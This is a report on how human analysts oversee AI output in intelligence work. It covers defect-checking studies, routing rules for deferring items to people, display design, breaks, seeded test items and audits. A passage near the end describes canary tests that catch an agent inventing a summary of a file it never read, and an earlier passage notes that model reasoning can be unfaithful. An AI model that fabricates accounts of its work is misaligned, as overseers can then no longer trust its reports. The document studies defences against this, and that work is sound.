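Participants fixed two more in other ways. The largest loss came between the first two stages. Many people reran the example supplied with the task or asked the agent to check its own code. In one task, the program had to subtract refunds from a customer's bill, and the agent's version ignored them. Rerunning the example would not necessarily reveal that, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. The nearest equivalent for a written assessment is to ask what evidence would show the conclusion to be wrong and then look for it. Checking the spelling of names and the format of citations would not test the conclusion.

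Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. A failure seems to have made people more careful, and a single success less careful again. However, only six people did tasks in the second order, and some defects were far harder than others, with success rates from 8% to 75%. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but they call the result suggestive. Over the whole session, people fixed about four in ten silent defects, whether these came before or after a visible failure.

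The evidence that feedback helped is firmer. After the first three tasks, participants learned how well their solutions had worked. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They recognised the defect more often when they checked, though they did not check more often. Practice may account for part of the improvement. Analysts who review assessments rarely get feedback this quickly, because nobody yet knows the outcome, such as whether a brigade will move.

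The experiment shows how checking varied over six short tasks, but it did not test a long exchange about one difficult question. Reviewers of assessments might do worse than reviewers of code, because a programmer can run a doubtful function in seconds and a forecast is harder to test. They might also do better, because they are trained analysts with a professional stake in the answer, whereas one participant in the experiment said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve much effort.

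### Arguments for and against delegation

Articles in *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's journal, differ in how they approach delegating such work to machines. In *AI and Expertise*, a counterintelligence analyst who uses the pen name William Martin starts from the point that intelligence is already a form of delegation. Policymakers cannot sit in on another country's deliberations, so an intelligence service observes and interprets for them. If so, delegating a task is not objectionable in itself. But policymakers can question the officers who briefed them and hold a service to its standards. By the same reasoning, analysts should delegate to a model only work that somebody can still question and check.

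*Emergent Intelligence*, from the journal's December 2025 issue, is more enthusiastic and proposes teams of people and machines in which collection, analysis and dissemination happen at the same time instead of in sequence. This could get warnings out sooner, but it could also remove the pause between drafting and release, when a second person reads the draft.

Debora Pfaff of the National Intelligence University raises the most forceful objections. In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, published in the June 2026 issue, she argues that a language model affects how analysts frame a problem before they reach any conclusion. She expects analysts to give too much weight to text that sounds authoritative, and to accept it uncritically when they are short of time. She also fears that models will steer them towards mainstream interpretations, when the profession's standards call for dissent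 and alternatives.

Pfaff offers no measurements, and her arguments vary in strength. She supports her claim that AI cannot think by noting that a language model, if asked, will produce a statement that it cannot generate new knowledge. A model's description of itself is poor evidence of what it can do. But her worry about review doesn't depend on that claim, because even a machine that reasoned well would make errors that somebody had to find. The programming experiment partly supports the worry about uncritical acceptance, while the German experiment found no rise in confidence among people with an AI tool. Neither experiment tested whether AI narrows the range of explanations that analysts consider.

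Among other things, Pfaff recommends that agencies label the AI's contribution, record the prompts, use several models and keep logs for reviews after mistakes. Labels and logs would at least let investigators find out whether a model wrote a sentence that turned out to be wrong. Using several models is a weaker safeguard than using several sources. Two models that read the same pair of fuel reports may both wrongly count the reports as independent, and the models' agreement would then look like confirmation.

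*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a British study, argues that a service that refuses to use AI risks breaching the British standard of comprehensive coverage, because people alone cannot read all the relevant material. It also warns that AI adds to the uncertainty in an assessment. A human team that misses the one report contradicting its conclusion has also failed on sourcing and alternatives, so a fair test compares AI-assisted drafts with those people produce unaided in the same time.

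*After the Intelligence Cycle* suggests that AI could make analysis easier to check, because analysts would have time to keep a searchable log of each hypothesis and each weighing of sources. The log would help an investigator months later, but it would also give the reviewer more to read when checking the assessment.

### Loss of skill

Analysts learn to judge sources partly by writing drafts that more experienced colleagues critique. Pfaff expects junior analysts to develop judgement more slowly because AI will reduce this exchange with mentors. This worry has a long history in other fields. *Looks Fine to Me* cites Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that automating routine work takes away the experience people need to step in when the machine fails.

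No published study appears to have measured analysts' unaided work before and after they began to use language models. The available evidence is fragmentary. One participant interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me*, who was describing work outside intelligence, had the impression that their coding skills were "getting rusty because I generate everything from AI".

The same study shows why a loss of skill would matter. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so it did not make up for weak knowledge of the subject. If 20 drafts each contained a hidden error, reviewers would leave about nine errors uncorrected at the advanced rate and about twelve at the intermediate rate. But these figures compare different people, with only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and they don't show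 that anyone's skill declined.

In the training experiment with US analysts, half an hour of teaching improved a narrow visual skill, which gives some grounds for optimism. Judging whether a source is lying, or whether two reports share an origin, probably takes far longer to learn or relearn. An experienced analyst who stops drafting may lose fluency but still know what a sound argument looks like, while a recruit who has always edited a model's drafts may never have learned this. The risk to recruits seems more serious, although that is a judgement about how people learn, not a finding.

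A service could miss either problem for years, because assisted work may stay good while unaided skill declines. To find out, it would have to take the tool away for a while and give analysts old cases whose outcomes are known. If it assigned new recruits at random to write their first year's drafts with or without a model, the same cases would show whether early reliance on AI had held them back. Testing recruits before the year began would also show how far each group had improved. (Some services might prefer to rotate everyone between assisted and unassisted work, which would protect skills but make the effect harder to measure.)

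## Deciding what goes to the analyst and how it is shown

A service that can't find more rested analysts can still choose which items to send to a person and what to show alongside them. Under plausible costs, tiredness hardly changes the threshold for sending an item to an analyst, so it is little reason to send fewer.

### When a review is worth the time

A service should send an item to a person when the expected cost of the machine deciding alone exceeds the expected cost of human error plus the cost of the review time. If the machine would otherwise dismiss the item, that means

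p × C(M) > p × m × C(M) + (1 − p) × f × C(FA) + R

Here p is the probability that the item contains a target, and C(M) and C(FA) are again the harms of a miss and a false alarm. The analyst misses a share m of targets and wrongly reports a share f of harmless items. R is the cost of the time a review takes, which the service pays whatever the item turns out to be. Solving for p gives the cut-off:

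p* = [R + f × C(FA)] / [(1 − m) × C(M) + f × C(FA)]

Horvitz's threshold for alerts works in a similar way, but it takes no account of mistakes by the person who receives the alert.

Suppose that each miss carries a penalty of 50, each false alarm 1 and each review 1. The table compares two analysts on the earlier queue of 18 real and 200 false alerts. One of them is tired and has the error rates of the analyst who grew stricter during a watch.

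| | Fresh analyst | Tired analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Targets missed | 15% | 30% |
| Harmless items reported | 10% | 4% |
| Cut-off for sending an item | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| Total cost of reviewing the 218 alerts | 373 | 496 |

Fatigue doubles the analyst's misses but barely changes the cut-off, which depends on the share of targets the analyst finds. That share falls only from 85% to 70%, and even a tired analyst does far better than a machine that dismisses everything. If false alarms stayed at 10%, the analyst would have to miss about 58% of targets before the cut-off doubled.

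Only items with a probability between 2.6% and 3.0% should therefore go to the fresh analyst but not to the tired one. Withholding such an item from the tired analyst saves at most 0.14. Even if 50 of the 218 alerts fell in that band, the service would save less than 7. Giving the whole queue to a fresh analyst, if one is free, would save 123.

The burden of a review, R, has a much larger effect. It rises when a team is short of staff, and at R = 4 the fresh analyst's cut-off is 9.6%.

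The adjustment for fatigue can reverse when false alarms do serious harm. If a false report might lead to a strike and would do as much harm as a miss, the cut-off is 12.6% for the fresh analyst and 8.1% for the tired one, who raises fewer false alarms, so the service should send the tired analyst more items.

The example also assumes that the machine is not authorized to report anything itself. If it were, a false report would cost no more than a review, and the lowest-cost policy would be to report everything above about 2% without human review. A service that finds this policy unacceptable either thinks a false report costs more than 1 or requires human review for reasons other than cost.

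### Learning to defer

To apply the rule, a service has to estimate p for each item and the error rates for each analyst. Learning to defer is a family of methods that estimate both from past decisions and divide the items between a classifier and people. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, set out a version that many later ones build on. They train a network on items that have both the correct answer and an expert's answer. The network has one output for each category and one for "defer", and training strengthens the "defer" output on items that the expert got right. With enough data, the network defers when the expert is more likely to be right than the classifier.

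The simplest version assigns a penalty of 1 to every error and no penalty to using the expert's time, but Mozannar and Sontag also allow other penalties, including one for asking the expert. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) sets the penalty for deferring at α × (expert error) + β, where α weights the expert's error and β is a fixed penalty for review time.

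Counting all errors equally can give perverse results when targets are rare. Suppose the classifier is 93% sure that a segment is empty. On such segments, the fresh analyst in the example would be right 90% of the time and the tired one 94%, because the tired one reports less. A system that maximised accuracy would therefore dismiss the segment if the fresh analyst were on duty but send it to the tired one. If a miss is assigned a loss of 50, the segment should go to whichever analyst is on duty. The expected loss is 3.5 if the machine dismisses the segment, 2.1 if the tired analyst reviews it and 1.6 if the fresh one does.

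*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) weights errors by how serious they are instead. A classifier estimates p, and a second model predicts whether a particular reviewer will be right about a particular item. A solver then assigns a whole batch at once without exceeding anyone's capacity. The second model can be trained on only one reviewer's answer per item, which suits a watch where one analyst handles each alert, but the training data must also show whether that answer was correct.

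The team tested the system on simulated bank account applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent. Depending on the test, missing a fraud cost about 3.5 to 88 times as much as wrongly rejecting a customer. The system reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%. But the nine fraud analysts were also simulated, and their error rates did not change with time on task. The analysts and the classifier had to take roughly equal shares of the work, so the result is mainly evidence about who should get which item, not how many items people should see. Most of the team worked for Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software.

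Researchers disagree about whether to train the classifier and the deferral rule together. Mozannar and Sontag favour joint training because it lets a classifier of limited capacity specialise in the items it will keep. Alves and colleagues object that such a classifier will be weakest on the items meant for people, so the system will perform poorly when people are unavailable. The objection is serious on a watch, where illness or a staff cut could leave the classifier to handle those items.

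Two recent methods account for changes in the person's performance. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, trained systems on the accuracy curves of three people who had labelled photographs, then replayed 200 of each person's real answers. Accuracy was 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points higher than with a system that ignored time, though the smallest gain could be due to chance. In simulations based on the same curves, withholding all feedback about the person's recent answers reduced accuracy by at most 0.36 points. Most of the benefit came from having learned how that person's accuracy usually changed over a session, though feedback mattered more when the simulated person departed from that pattern. If this holds for analysts, a timetable might do nearly as well as continuous monitoring, which Mou and colleagues warn employers could misuse to watch individual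 workers.

The other method, *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, scored 0.9 to 3 points higher than the best competing method on a summary measure of accuracy. All the tests used simulated people, and the advantage of combining people and machines largely disappeared when the simulated people kept performing well.

Both methods look more useful than the worked example suggests, partly because they count all errors equally, so a small fall in human accuracy can change who should decide many items. In a chest X-ray test, Mou and colleagues also exaggerated the decline in performance to make differences between methods visible.

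Fatigue doesn't always make people more cautious, either. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose false-alarm rate rose from about 17% in the early morning to 28% in the late morning. With the costs from the example and a constant miss rate of 15%, that rise would move the cut-off only from 2.7% to 3.0%. A system that stopped sending items to a tired analyst would also get no evidence of whether the analyst had recovered, so Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally sending one to find out.

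Routing can also change the error rates it relies on. In the user study in *Too Much of the Same*, participants were less accurate on whichever category made up most of the cases they received. One possible explanation, which the researchers don't consider proven, is that after a long run of identical answers, people begin to feel that a different one is due. If this is right, an analyst with a queue of mostly false alerts would wrongly confirm more of them. The low-prevalence effect would do the opposite, leading the analyst to miss more real ones. Either way, a service that changes its routing should measure its analysts' error rates again.

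The service should also check whether sending items to people improves decisions. Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, offer a method that works even when the service has only the human's answer for deferred items. Items with probabilities of 2.5% and 2.7% are nearly alike, but with a cut-off of 2.6%, only those at 2.7% go to a person. If decisions are clearly better just above the cut-off than just below it, human review is the likely reason. The comparison applies only to items near the cut-off, and the service has to find out what those items really contained. It would also need many of them, since 1,000 items at that level contain only about 26 targets.

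### Cyber alerts on a submarine

In *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, Conklin, Gao and North (2026) propose routing alerts by the operator's condition as well as the risk of each alert. Their example is a submarine fire control technician, who tracks other vessels, helps plan the use of weapons and, in their concept, also monitors the security of a network of nearly 1,000 devices. The alert queue mixes signs of an intrusion with notices about outdated printer software.

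The proposed system estimates the technician's workload from data that the submarine already records. A torpedo in the water, more than 15 contacts to track, or three manoeuvres within an hour would each count as high load. The system also estimates the submarine's exposure to attack, mainly from whether its external communications are active. High load raises the threshold for showing low-value alerts, and high exposure lowers it. The system then either handles and logs each alert automatically, shows the technician the riskiest step in the AI's reasoning, shows all of the reasoning, or passes the alert to experts ashore.

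Conklin and colleagues have not tested any of this. They describe their central claim as a hypothesis that such data can predict how well a person reviews alerts, and they say the workload rules still need to be calibrated against recorded data and people's actual performance. Their supporting evidence comes from other settings. Laboratory systems have estimated mental workload with more than 90% accuracy, but they used body-worn sensors and eye trackers, which the team considers impractical on a submarine. Other researchers have estimated drivers' workload from traffic and road conditions, which is closer to the proposal. The team also cites a company's 2023 report that security centres receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day and can't deal with 67% of them, but this is evidence only that the problem exists.

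The design also has two inconsistencies. The paper argues that the conditions that raise the technician's load also cut the submarine off from help. But its rules assign low load to running deep, when the submarine is cut off, and high load to periscope depth, when it may be able to communicate. The paper also warns that an adversary could manipulate alert volume, yet it uses alert volume as one input for estimating the technician's capacity. An attacker might flood the queue to make the system show the technician less.

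The best argument for the proposal is that handling an alert takes attention away from more urgent work, such as saving a ship during a torpedo attack. This holds even if busy people don't make more errors. In the worked example, raising R from 1 to 10 moves the fresh analyst's cut-off from 2.6% to about 24%. An intelligence watch supporting a live operation may have equally good reason to hold back doubtful alerts for a few minutes. It can do so without measuring the analysts' tiredness, but someone has to review the delayed alerts later.

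The main attraction of automation that adapts to workload is that it takes almost no extra time per item. Other designs measure workload through brain activity, heart rate or errors on the task. Conklin and colleagues cite an experiment that used brain activity to trigger automation in a realistic air traffic control setting. They also acknowledge that because their own design has the machine take over more of the work whenever the technician is busy, the technician may get used to approving whatever it does. They would therefore make people review some alerts at intervals even when the system could handle them.

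### What to show beside an item

*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) treats routing and display as one decision. Its method chooses an expert and what information, if any, to give that expert, because the same source can correct one person's mistake but add little for another.

Most displays intended to make people think harder also slow them down. If a review takes 45 seconds and costs 1 unit, each extra second per alert adds about 4.8 units to the cost of the 218-alert queue. To offset that, the analyst's miss rate has to fall by about half a percentage point per added second. The times in the next table are assumptions, and the last column ignores any change in false alarms.

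| Addition to each review | Assumed extra time | Extra time for 218 alerts | Fall in misses needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glancing at a confidence label | 2 seconds | 7 minutes | 1 percentage point |
| Recording a judgement before seeing the machine's | 10 seconds | 36 minutes | 5 percentage points |
| Reading an explanation | 20 seconds | 73 minutes | 11 percentage points |

The fresh analyst misses only 15% of targets, so if a design adds more than about 28 seconds to every alert, the extra time outweighs any possible reduction in misses. Slower designs are better reserved for the few items where an error would do the most harm.

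The aircraft survey and the emissions experiment suggested that judging first protects people from a machine's mistakes but may also make them keep their own. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) offers related evidence on whether to show the machine's answer at all. People classified images that a model had passed to them because it was unsure. They were right 58.4% of the time with no information about the model, and 61.9% when told only that the model had deferred. The model alone would have been right on 50% of these images.

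Some participants saw the model's answer. Average accuracy was 60.4% across the two groups who knew that the model had deferred and 57.4% across the two who didn't. If the groups were equal in size, people who saw both the deferral notice and the answer scored about 58.9%, and people who saw only the answer scored about 56.4%. Seeing the answer therefore lowered accuracy by two or three points. This is a good reason to hide the classifier's label on doubtful items, at least until the analyst has made a judgement, but not on items where the classifier is nearly always right, because the label is much more informative there. The experiment didn't test whether people do better if they judge first and then see the answer.

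The notice that the model had deferred raised accuracy by three points. It was in effect a confidence display with two levels. The researchers think it may have made people concentrate because they expected the images to be hard. An analyst who saw the same notice on every alert might soon stop paying attention to it.

A numerical score could be more informative, but only if engineers have corrected it for how rare targets are. Even then, it would not help analysts find targets that the classifier misses with high confidence.

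Explanations take the most time and have the least certain benefit. The published results of "Black Box Warfare" don't show whether more explanation made Israeli personnel better at rejecting the software's mistakes. Conklin and colleagues cite research showing that a language model's written reasoning often doesn't reflect how it reached its answer. A reviewer could therefore check every step of that reasoning and still not learn why the system flagged the item.

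Showing analysts evidence looks more promising than showing them an argument. Conklin and colleagues describe a long-running study in a security operations centre, where analysts used language models mainly to make sense of an incident rather than to identify it. The study recommended giving analysts evidence instead of recommendations. That fits the emissions experiment, in which people caught most of the errors they could see in the table. For video, the display could put a reference picture of the launcher next to the flagged segment. The analyst would no longer have to remember what the launcher looks like, so Parasuraman's results suggest that sensitivity should decline less over a watch. None of the studies described here tested this with analysts.

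Requiring a reason for every acceptance would probably reduce acceptances of all kinds, just as having to supply a value reduced rejections in the emissions experiment. In the example queue, the fresh analyst confirms about 35 alerts, 20 of them false, so writing reasons at 20 seconds each would take about 12 minutes. If the rule prevented all 20 false reports but led the analyst to dismiss one real launcher, it would still do more harm than good, because the example gives a miss a weight of 50. The rule makes more sense for approving strikes, where a wrong acceptance can kill someone.

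Requiring a reason for each dismissal instead would cover about 183 alerts and take an hour. Losing that hour is as bad as missing 1.6 targets, and the fresh analyst misses only 2.7 targets in the whole queue. A service could require a reason only when the analyst dismisses one of the highest-scoring alerts.

### What people asked for

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked people to oversee an AI and then design a better screen for doing so. Each of the four workshops had three participants, who were psychologists or computer scientists with grading experience. They had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks for 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Most began by trying to mark every answer themselves and compare their marks with the AI's. They later called this inefficient, and some felt bored, tired or useless.

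Participants wanted to know exactly what they were responsible for, and where the AI was strong or weak. They also wanted their work to matter to somebody. One had set out to catch errors that would make a student fail, and had a better experience than others in the group. This fits the simulated drone task, in which detection did not decline when participants could destroy the threats they found. Participants also wanted contact with others doing the same job, and some wanted to discuss decisions with the AI as if it were a colleague. Faas and colleagues caution that a human-like AI could make people rely on it too much.

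Their paper designs included progress bars, reminders to take breaks, and ways to sort answers by the AI's confidence. One participant wanted to begin with the least certain marks, "where they need me most". That could work for grading, but it would leave the AI's confident mistakes until last. Participants also proposed checking unusual answers and those with zero or full marks, which would catch some of these mistakes.

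One group separated finding errors from correcting them, and the emissions experiment supports that approach. An analyst on watch could mark a label as doubtful with one click and leave a colleague to identify the object.

Faas and colleagues used the results, along with research into what makes work satisfying, to draw up 12 points for designers to consider. They didn't measure whether any of the designs helped people find more errors, and none of the participants was recruited as an intelligence analyst. The workshops are better evidence of why oversight becomes tedious than of how to make it accurate.

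Two groups left out the buttons for accepting or rejecting each answer and kept only one for finishing the whole task, hoping to stop people from marking everything again. In an alert queue, the same change would mean that the machine's recommendations took effect unless an analyst stopped them, so an analyst who ran out of time would approve the rest of the queue without opening it.

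## Breaks, hidden test items and audits

European airport screeners may examine X-ray images of baggage for only 20 minutes at a time before they must take a ten-minute break or move to another job at the checkpoint. Many airports also hide test items in the normal workload to find out how many threats their screeners miss. Researchers have studied both practices with working screeners, and an intelligence service could copy them.

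### Twenty minutes at the screen

The 20-minute limit does not seem to be based on data about screeners' errors. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) believe that it came from laboratory research on watchkeeping, citing a personal communication from an airport security expert. American screeners have done the same job in 30-minute sessions, and in 2015 researchers were still proposing ways to find out whether 30 minutes was right.

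*Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) describes a direct laboratory test of breaks, in which 71 professional screeners examined images for an hour on two occasions. One group took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes, and the other worked straight through. Detection did not decline in either group. Breaks accounted for about 3% of the variation in hit rates, which could easily be chance, and for none of the variation in false alarms. They reduced distress by about 0.7 standard deviations. A trial of this size could have missed a moderate effect on detection, and threats were far more common than at an airport, appearing in at least one bag in eight.

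Buser and colleagues then tried longer sessions at an airport for four months. They let 22 screeners work for up to an hour and stop early if they felt tired, while 19 others kept to about 20 minutes. The first group averaged 35 minutes. The two groups detected almost the same share of hidden test items, 85.5% and 85.7%, and the group with longer sessions reported no more distress than the other.

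Detection fell during a session only when screeners were processing many images per minute. The published odds ratios imply a drop from about 87% early in a session to 81% late in one when the load was high. At an average load, the drop was from 87% to 85%, which could be chance. Early and late mean one standard deviation before and after the average elapsed time, and a high load is one standard deviation above average. An earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez found a similar pattern. Among screeners who handled more than 5.4 images a minute, the hit rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30, so the share of threats they missed roughly doubled. This is the best error data for a limit of 20 to 30 minutes, but it supports one only for busy periods.

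The four-month trial may understate the decline. Screeners who felt tired could leave, so those still at the screen after 50 minutes may have been the most alert. The screeners also worked in a quiet room away from the checkpoint. The analysis covered sessions between 04:00 and 20:00, so it provides little evidence about performance at night.

It is also unclear how long the benefit of a break lasts. Mackworth's half-hour rest restored detection for the next half-hour of watching, but none of these trials tested whether breaks early in a shift still help in the eighth hour. The length of the break may not matter much. Chavaillaz and colleagues had novices screen images for an hour with ten-minute breaks, five-minute breaks or breaks whenever they liked, and found no difference in performance.

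The screeners probably sustained their performance better than Mackworth's participants because they controlled the pace. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* reports that experts reading mammograms mostly improved with time on task. It points out that a tumour stays on the image for as long as the reader looks, whereas a radar signal disappears. An alert also stays in its queue until an analyst opens it, but a lorry can leave a live feed before anyone notices it. A limit of 20 or 30 minutes is therefore easier to justify for live video than for an alert queue, unless the queue is moving fast.

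Shorter sessions need more people. Keeping ten seats filled takes 15 analysts if each works 20 minutes and then rests for ten, but between 12 and 13 if each works 40 minutes before the same break. The longer sessions would free two or three analysts to do second readings, which might catch more errors than the extra breaks would prevent.

A single limit may also suit few people. Differences between screeners explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in detection as time on task, load, date and time of day combined. The 15 who answered a survey said screening became difficult after 39 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of nine minutes. Letting people stop when they choose would allow for these differences, but sleep-deprived people often misjudge how tired they are, so a service would still need a maximum.

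### Air traffic controllers' hours

Air traffic control rules limit the length of shifts as well as the time worked without a break. US federal regulations bar tower controllers from working more than ten consecutive hours, except in an emergency, and require a full day off in every seven. Britain's scheme for controllers' hours allows two hours of operational duty before a break of at least 30 minutes. European Union rules require each air traffic control provider to set its own maximum time without a break.

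These figures look more like expert judgement than counts of missed conflicts between aircraft. *Rostering in Air Traffic Control*, a review of research on controllers' schedules, says the findings on how long people can work without a break appear contradictory, perhaps because the jobs studied were so different. It also describes an index by Folkard and colleagues that is closer to error data, because it relates the type and length of shift, the number of consecutive shifts, the time since the last break and the length of breaks to how often incidents and near misses occur. Folkard's team found that fatigue and risk followed different trends, so the roster that leaves people least tired is not necessarily the safest. An intelligence unit would have to record its errors to build its own version, which would be difficult because most missed targets never come to light.

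Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend similar rules for people who supervise AI agents: enforced breaks, rotation between tasks or between assisted and unassisted work, and shifts that divide long jobs among several people. They argue that extended use of AI wears down the attention and skill that supervision requires. Breaks, rotation, hidden tests and audits should therefore be especially useful, because they don't rely on the supervisor's judgement at the time. For example, nobody has to notice their own tiredness before taking a compulsory break. But this is a position paper that tests none of its proposals, and the laboratory trial with screeners suggests that breaks may improve how people feel more than how much they detect.

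### Fake bombs in real bags

A seeded test item is an item with a known answer that a supervisor places in the normal workload. At airports, this method is called threat image projection. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to between 1% and 4% of passengers' bags. Screeners who report the threat learn at once that it was fictional and examine the bag again without it, and those who miss it are told they missed it. *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, traces the method's basic principles to work on radar operators and industrial inspectors that the psychologist Donald Broadbent discussed in 1964.

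During a watch, software could add a recording of a launcher to the alert queue and block the analyst's confirmation before it reached a customer. This would test only the analyst. If the unit fed such recordings to the classifier instead, it would also learn how often the classifier misses launchers. The result would apply only to targets like those recorded, so it would not show whether the classifier can recognise a launcher with new camouflage.

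A unit needs many seeds to estimate one analyst's miss rate precisely. If an analyst misses 6 of 60, the miss rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 20%. If the same analyst misses 12 of 60 the following month, the observed miss rate doubles, but a difference at least that large would occur about one time in eight even if nothing had changed. With 60 misses in 600 seeds, the interval narrows to between 8% and 13%.

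Airport data show how many seeds it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million responses to fake threats by 728 screeners over four years. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than luck. About 100 seeds per person gave a reliability of 0.7, and the effect of using more or fewer followed the Spearman–Brown formula:

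r₂ = k r₁ / [1 + (k − 1) r₁]

Here r₁ is the reliability of the original test and r₂ is the reliability of a test k times as long. The table applies the formula to an analyst who handles the queue described earlier, 218 alerts a shift, with seeds added at a rate of 3%, or six or seven a shift. It assumes that analysts differ from one another about as much as screeners do.

| Seeds per analyst | Reliability | Shifts needed |
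|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.58 | 9 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 15 |
| 171 | 0.80 | 26 |
| 386 | 0.90 | 59 |

Buser and colleagues consider 0.7 enough for a first indication but recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the person. At many European airports, screeners who fall below a minimum score must retrain and pass a test before they return to the X-ray machine. An intelligence unit that applied the same rule after nine shifts would make some analysts retrain only because they had been unlucky.

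Seeds also become less informative as people learn them. In the first half-year of the airport data, reaching a reliability of 0.7 took 92 seeds. By the eighth, it took 205, probably because detection had improved so much that most screeners scored near the top. Buser suggests replacing some of the images regularly, for example a tenth each year, but this airport said it already replaced at least that many.

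Screeners who caught more fake threats did also catch more in realistic tests, in which people tried to smuggle real weapons or dummy bombs past the checkpoint. Overall, screeners caught about 80% of the smuggled items. But each screener in this analysis had faced only two or three such tests in four years, too few to judge anyone individually. The nearest equivalent for video analysts would be to drive a friendly launcher under a drone's route without telling the analysts on duty.

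Testing for fatigue takes even more seeds. Suppose a unit's analysts miss 15% of targets in the first hour of a shift and 25% in the last. The unit would need about 250 seeds in each of those hours to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 20 analysts each received one seed in the first hour and one in the last, the unit would have enough after 13 shifts. It can therefore learn how fatigue affects the whole team long before it can learn much about any one analyst.

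Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors, called canaries, in an AI agent's output. A missed canary would trigger a break, a rotation or retraining. However, an analyst who normally misses 15% of targets and receives six canaries a shift has a 62% chance of missing at least one. A single miss is therefore weak evidence that performance has dropped. It is enough to justify a break, which takes little time, but not retraining.

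The same method could test people who review drafts, for example by planting a false date or a citation that doesn't support its claim. The unit would have to record every planted error and remove it before release, or it could misinform its customers. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest canaries for the agent, such as asking it to summarise a deliberately deleted file. If the agent returns a summary, the reviewer knows not to trust its account of what it has read.

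### Seeds that look fake or make targets common

Some fake threats are easy to spot because they look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 such images from an airport. The screeners found a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario in 34% of them. In some, the threat appeared to pass through a solid object such as the heel of a shoe, and in others it lay where no terrorist would hide it. These problems affected 65% of the images in which the software had added the threat to loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those in which it had used a bag.

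Flaws of this kind inflate scores slightly. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 other screeners search the same images. Threats were easier to find when they lay at an odd angle to everything around them, but not when they seemed to pass through other objects. Without the badly angled threats, the airport's recorded miss rate would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%. The experiment didn't test whether screeners learn to look for signs of fakery and pay less attention to real weapons, which would be a more serious problem.

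A launcher pasted into drone video as a test might have a shadow pointing the wrong way. Archive footage of a real launcher would avoid that problem, but an analyst might remember the clip or notice that it showed the wrong season. A unit could ask its analysts afterwards which items they had suspected were tests, and compare their scores on only the test items they hadn't suspected.

Even a perfect hidden test item affects the performance it measures, because it makes targets less rare. In Buser's laboratory trial, screeners had more hits and more false alarms when half of the bags contained a threat than when one in eight did. The appropriate measure of sensitivity hardly changed, so the screeners had mainly become more willing to report a threat.

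The usual measure of sensitivity, d′, assumes that the evidence for targets varies as much as the evidence for harmless items, which doesn't seem to hold for baggage. Buser therefore recommends dₐ, which allows for unequal variation. Suppose that after a unit adds seeds, an analyst's false-alarm rate rises from 4% to 10% and the hit rate from 77% to 85%. Measured by d′, sensitivity falls from about 2.5 to 2.32, but measured by dₐ it stays at about 2.2. A unit that used d′ could wrongly conclude that the seeds had made the analyst worse at telling targets from harmless items, when the analyst had only become more willing to report targets.

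In the queue of 218 alerts, seeds at a rate of 3% would raise the share of targets from about 8% to 11%, which would probably have little effect. Among the unflagged segments, the same rate would make targets about 150 times as common. Seeds could therefore help most when analysts watch a live feed or search unflagged footage, though they would also lead to more false reports.

The benefit would probably fade soon after the seeds stopped. Buser's screeners knew in advance how common threats would be, but they still needed about 20 minutes of experience to adjust fully. If analysts adapt as quickly when seeds disappear, a unit that used seeds one week in four would record a detection rate that didn't apply to the other three weeks.

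### Checking what nobody reported

Auditors look for errors among real items. In the example of 10,000 segments, two targets are among the 9,782 that the classifier didn't flag. An auditor who examines 500 of these at random has only a 10% chance of finding at least one target, even if the auditor recognises every target on sight. For a 50% chance, the auditor would have to examine about 2,900.

An audit that finds no targets is only weak evidence that the classifier missed none. If none of the 500 audited segments contains a target, the true share could still be as high as 0.6%, which would mean 58 missed targets. Since the classifier flagged 18 targets, it might have found anywhere from a quarter of them to all of them.

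Checking 500 segments a day at 45 seconds each would take over six hours of staff time daily, and a month of checking would turn up about three targets. A unit that found three would estimate that the classifier misses two a day, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to nearly 6.

Auditors find more targets for the same effort by sampling near the threshold than by sampling at random. In the earlier comparison of two thresholds, the 400 segments just below the stricter one contained one of the two missing targets, whereas a random sample of 400 would contain 0.08 on average. But the other target had a low score, perhaps because of camouflage that was not in the classifier's training data, and an auditor who looked only near the threshold would miss it.

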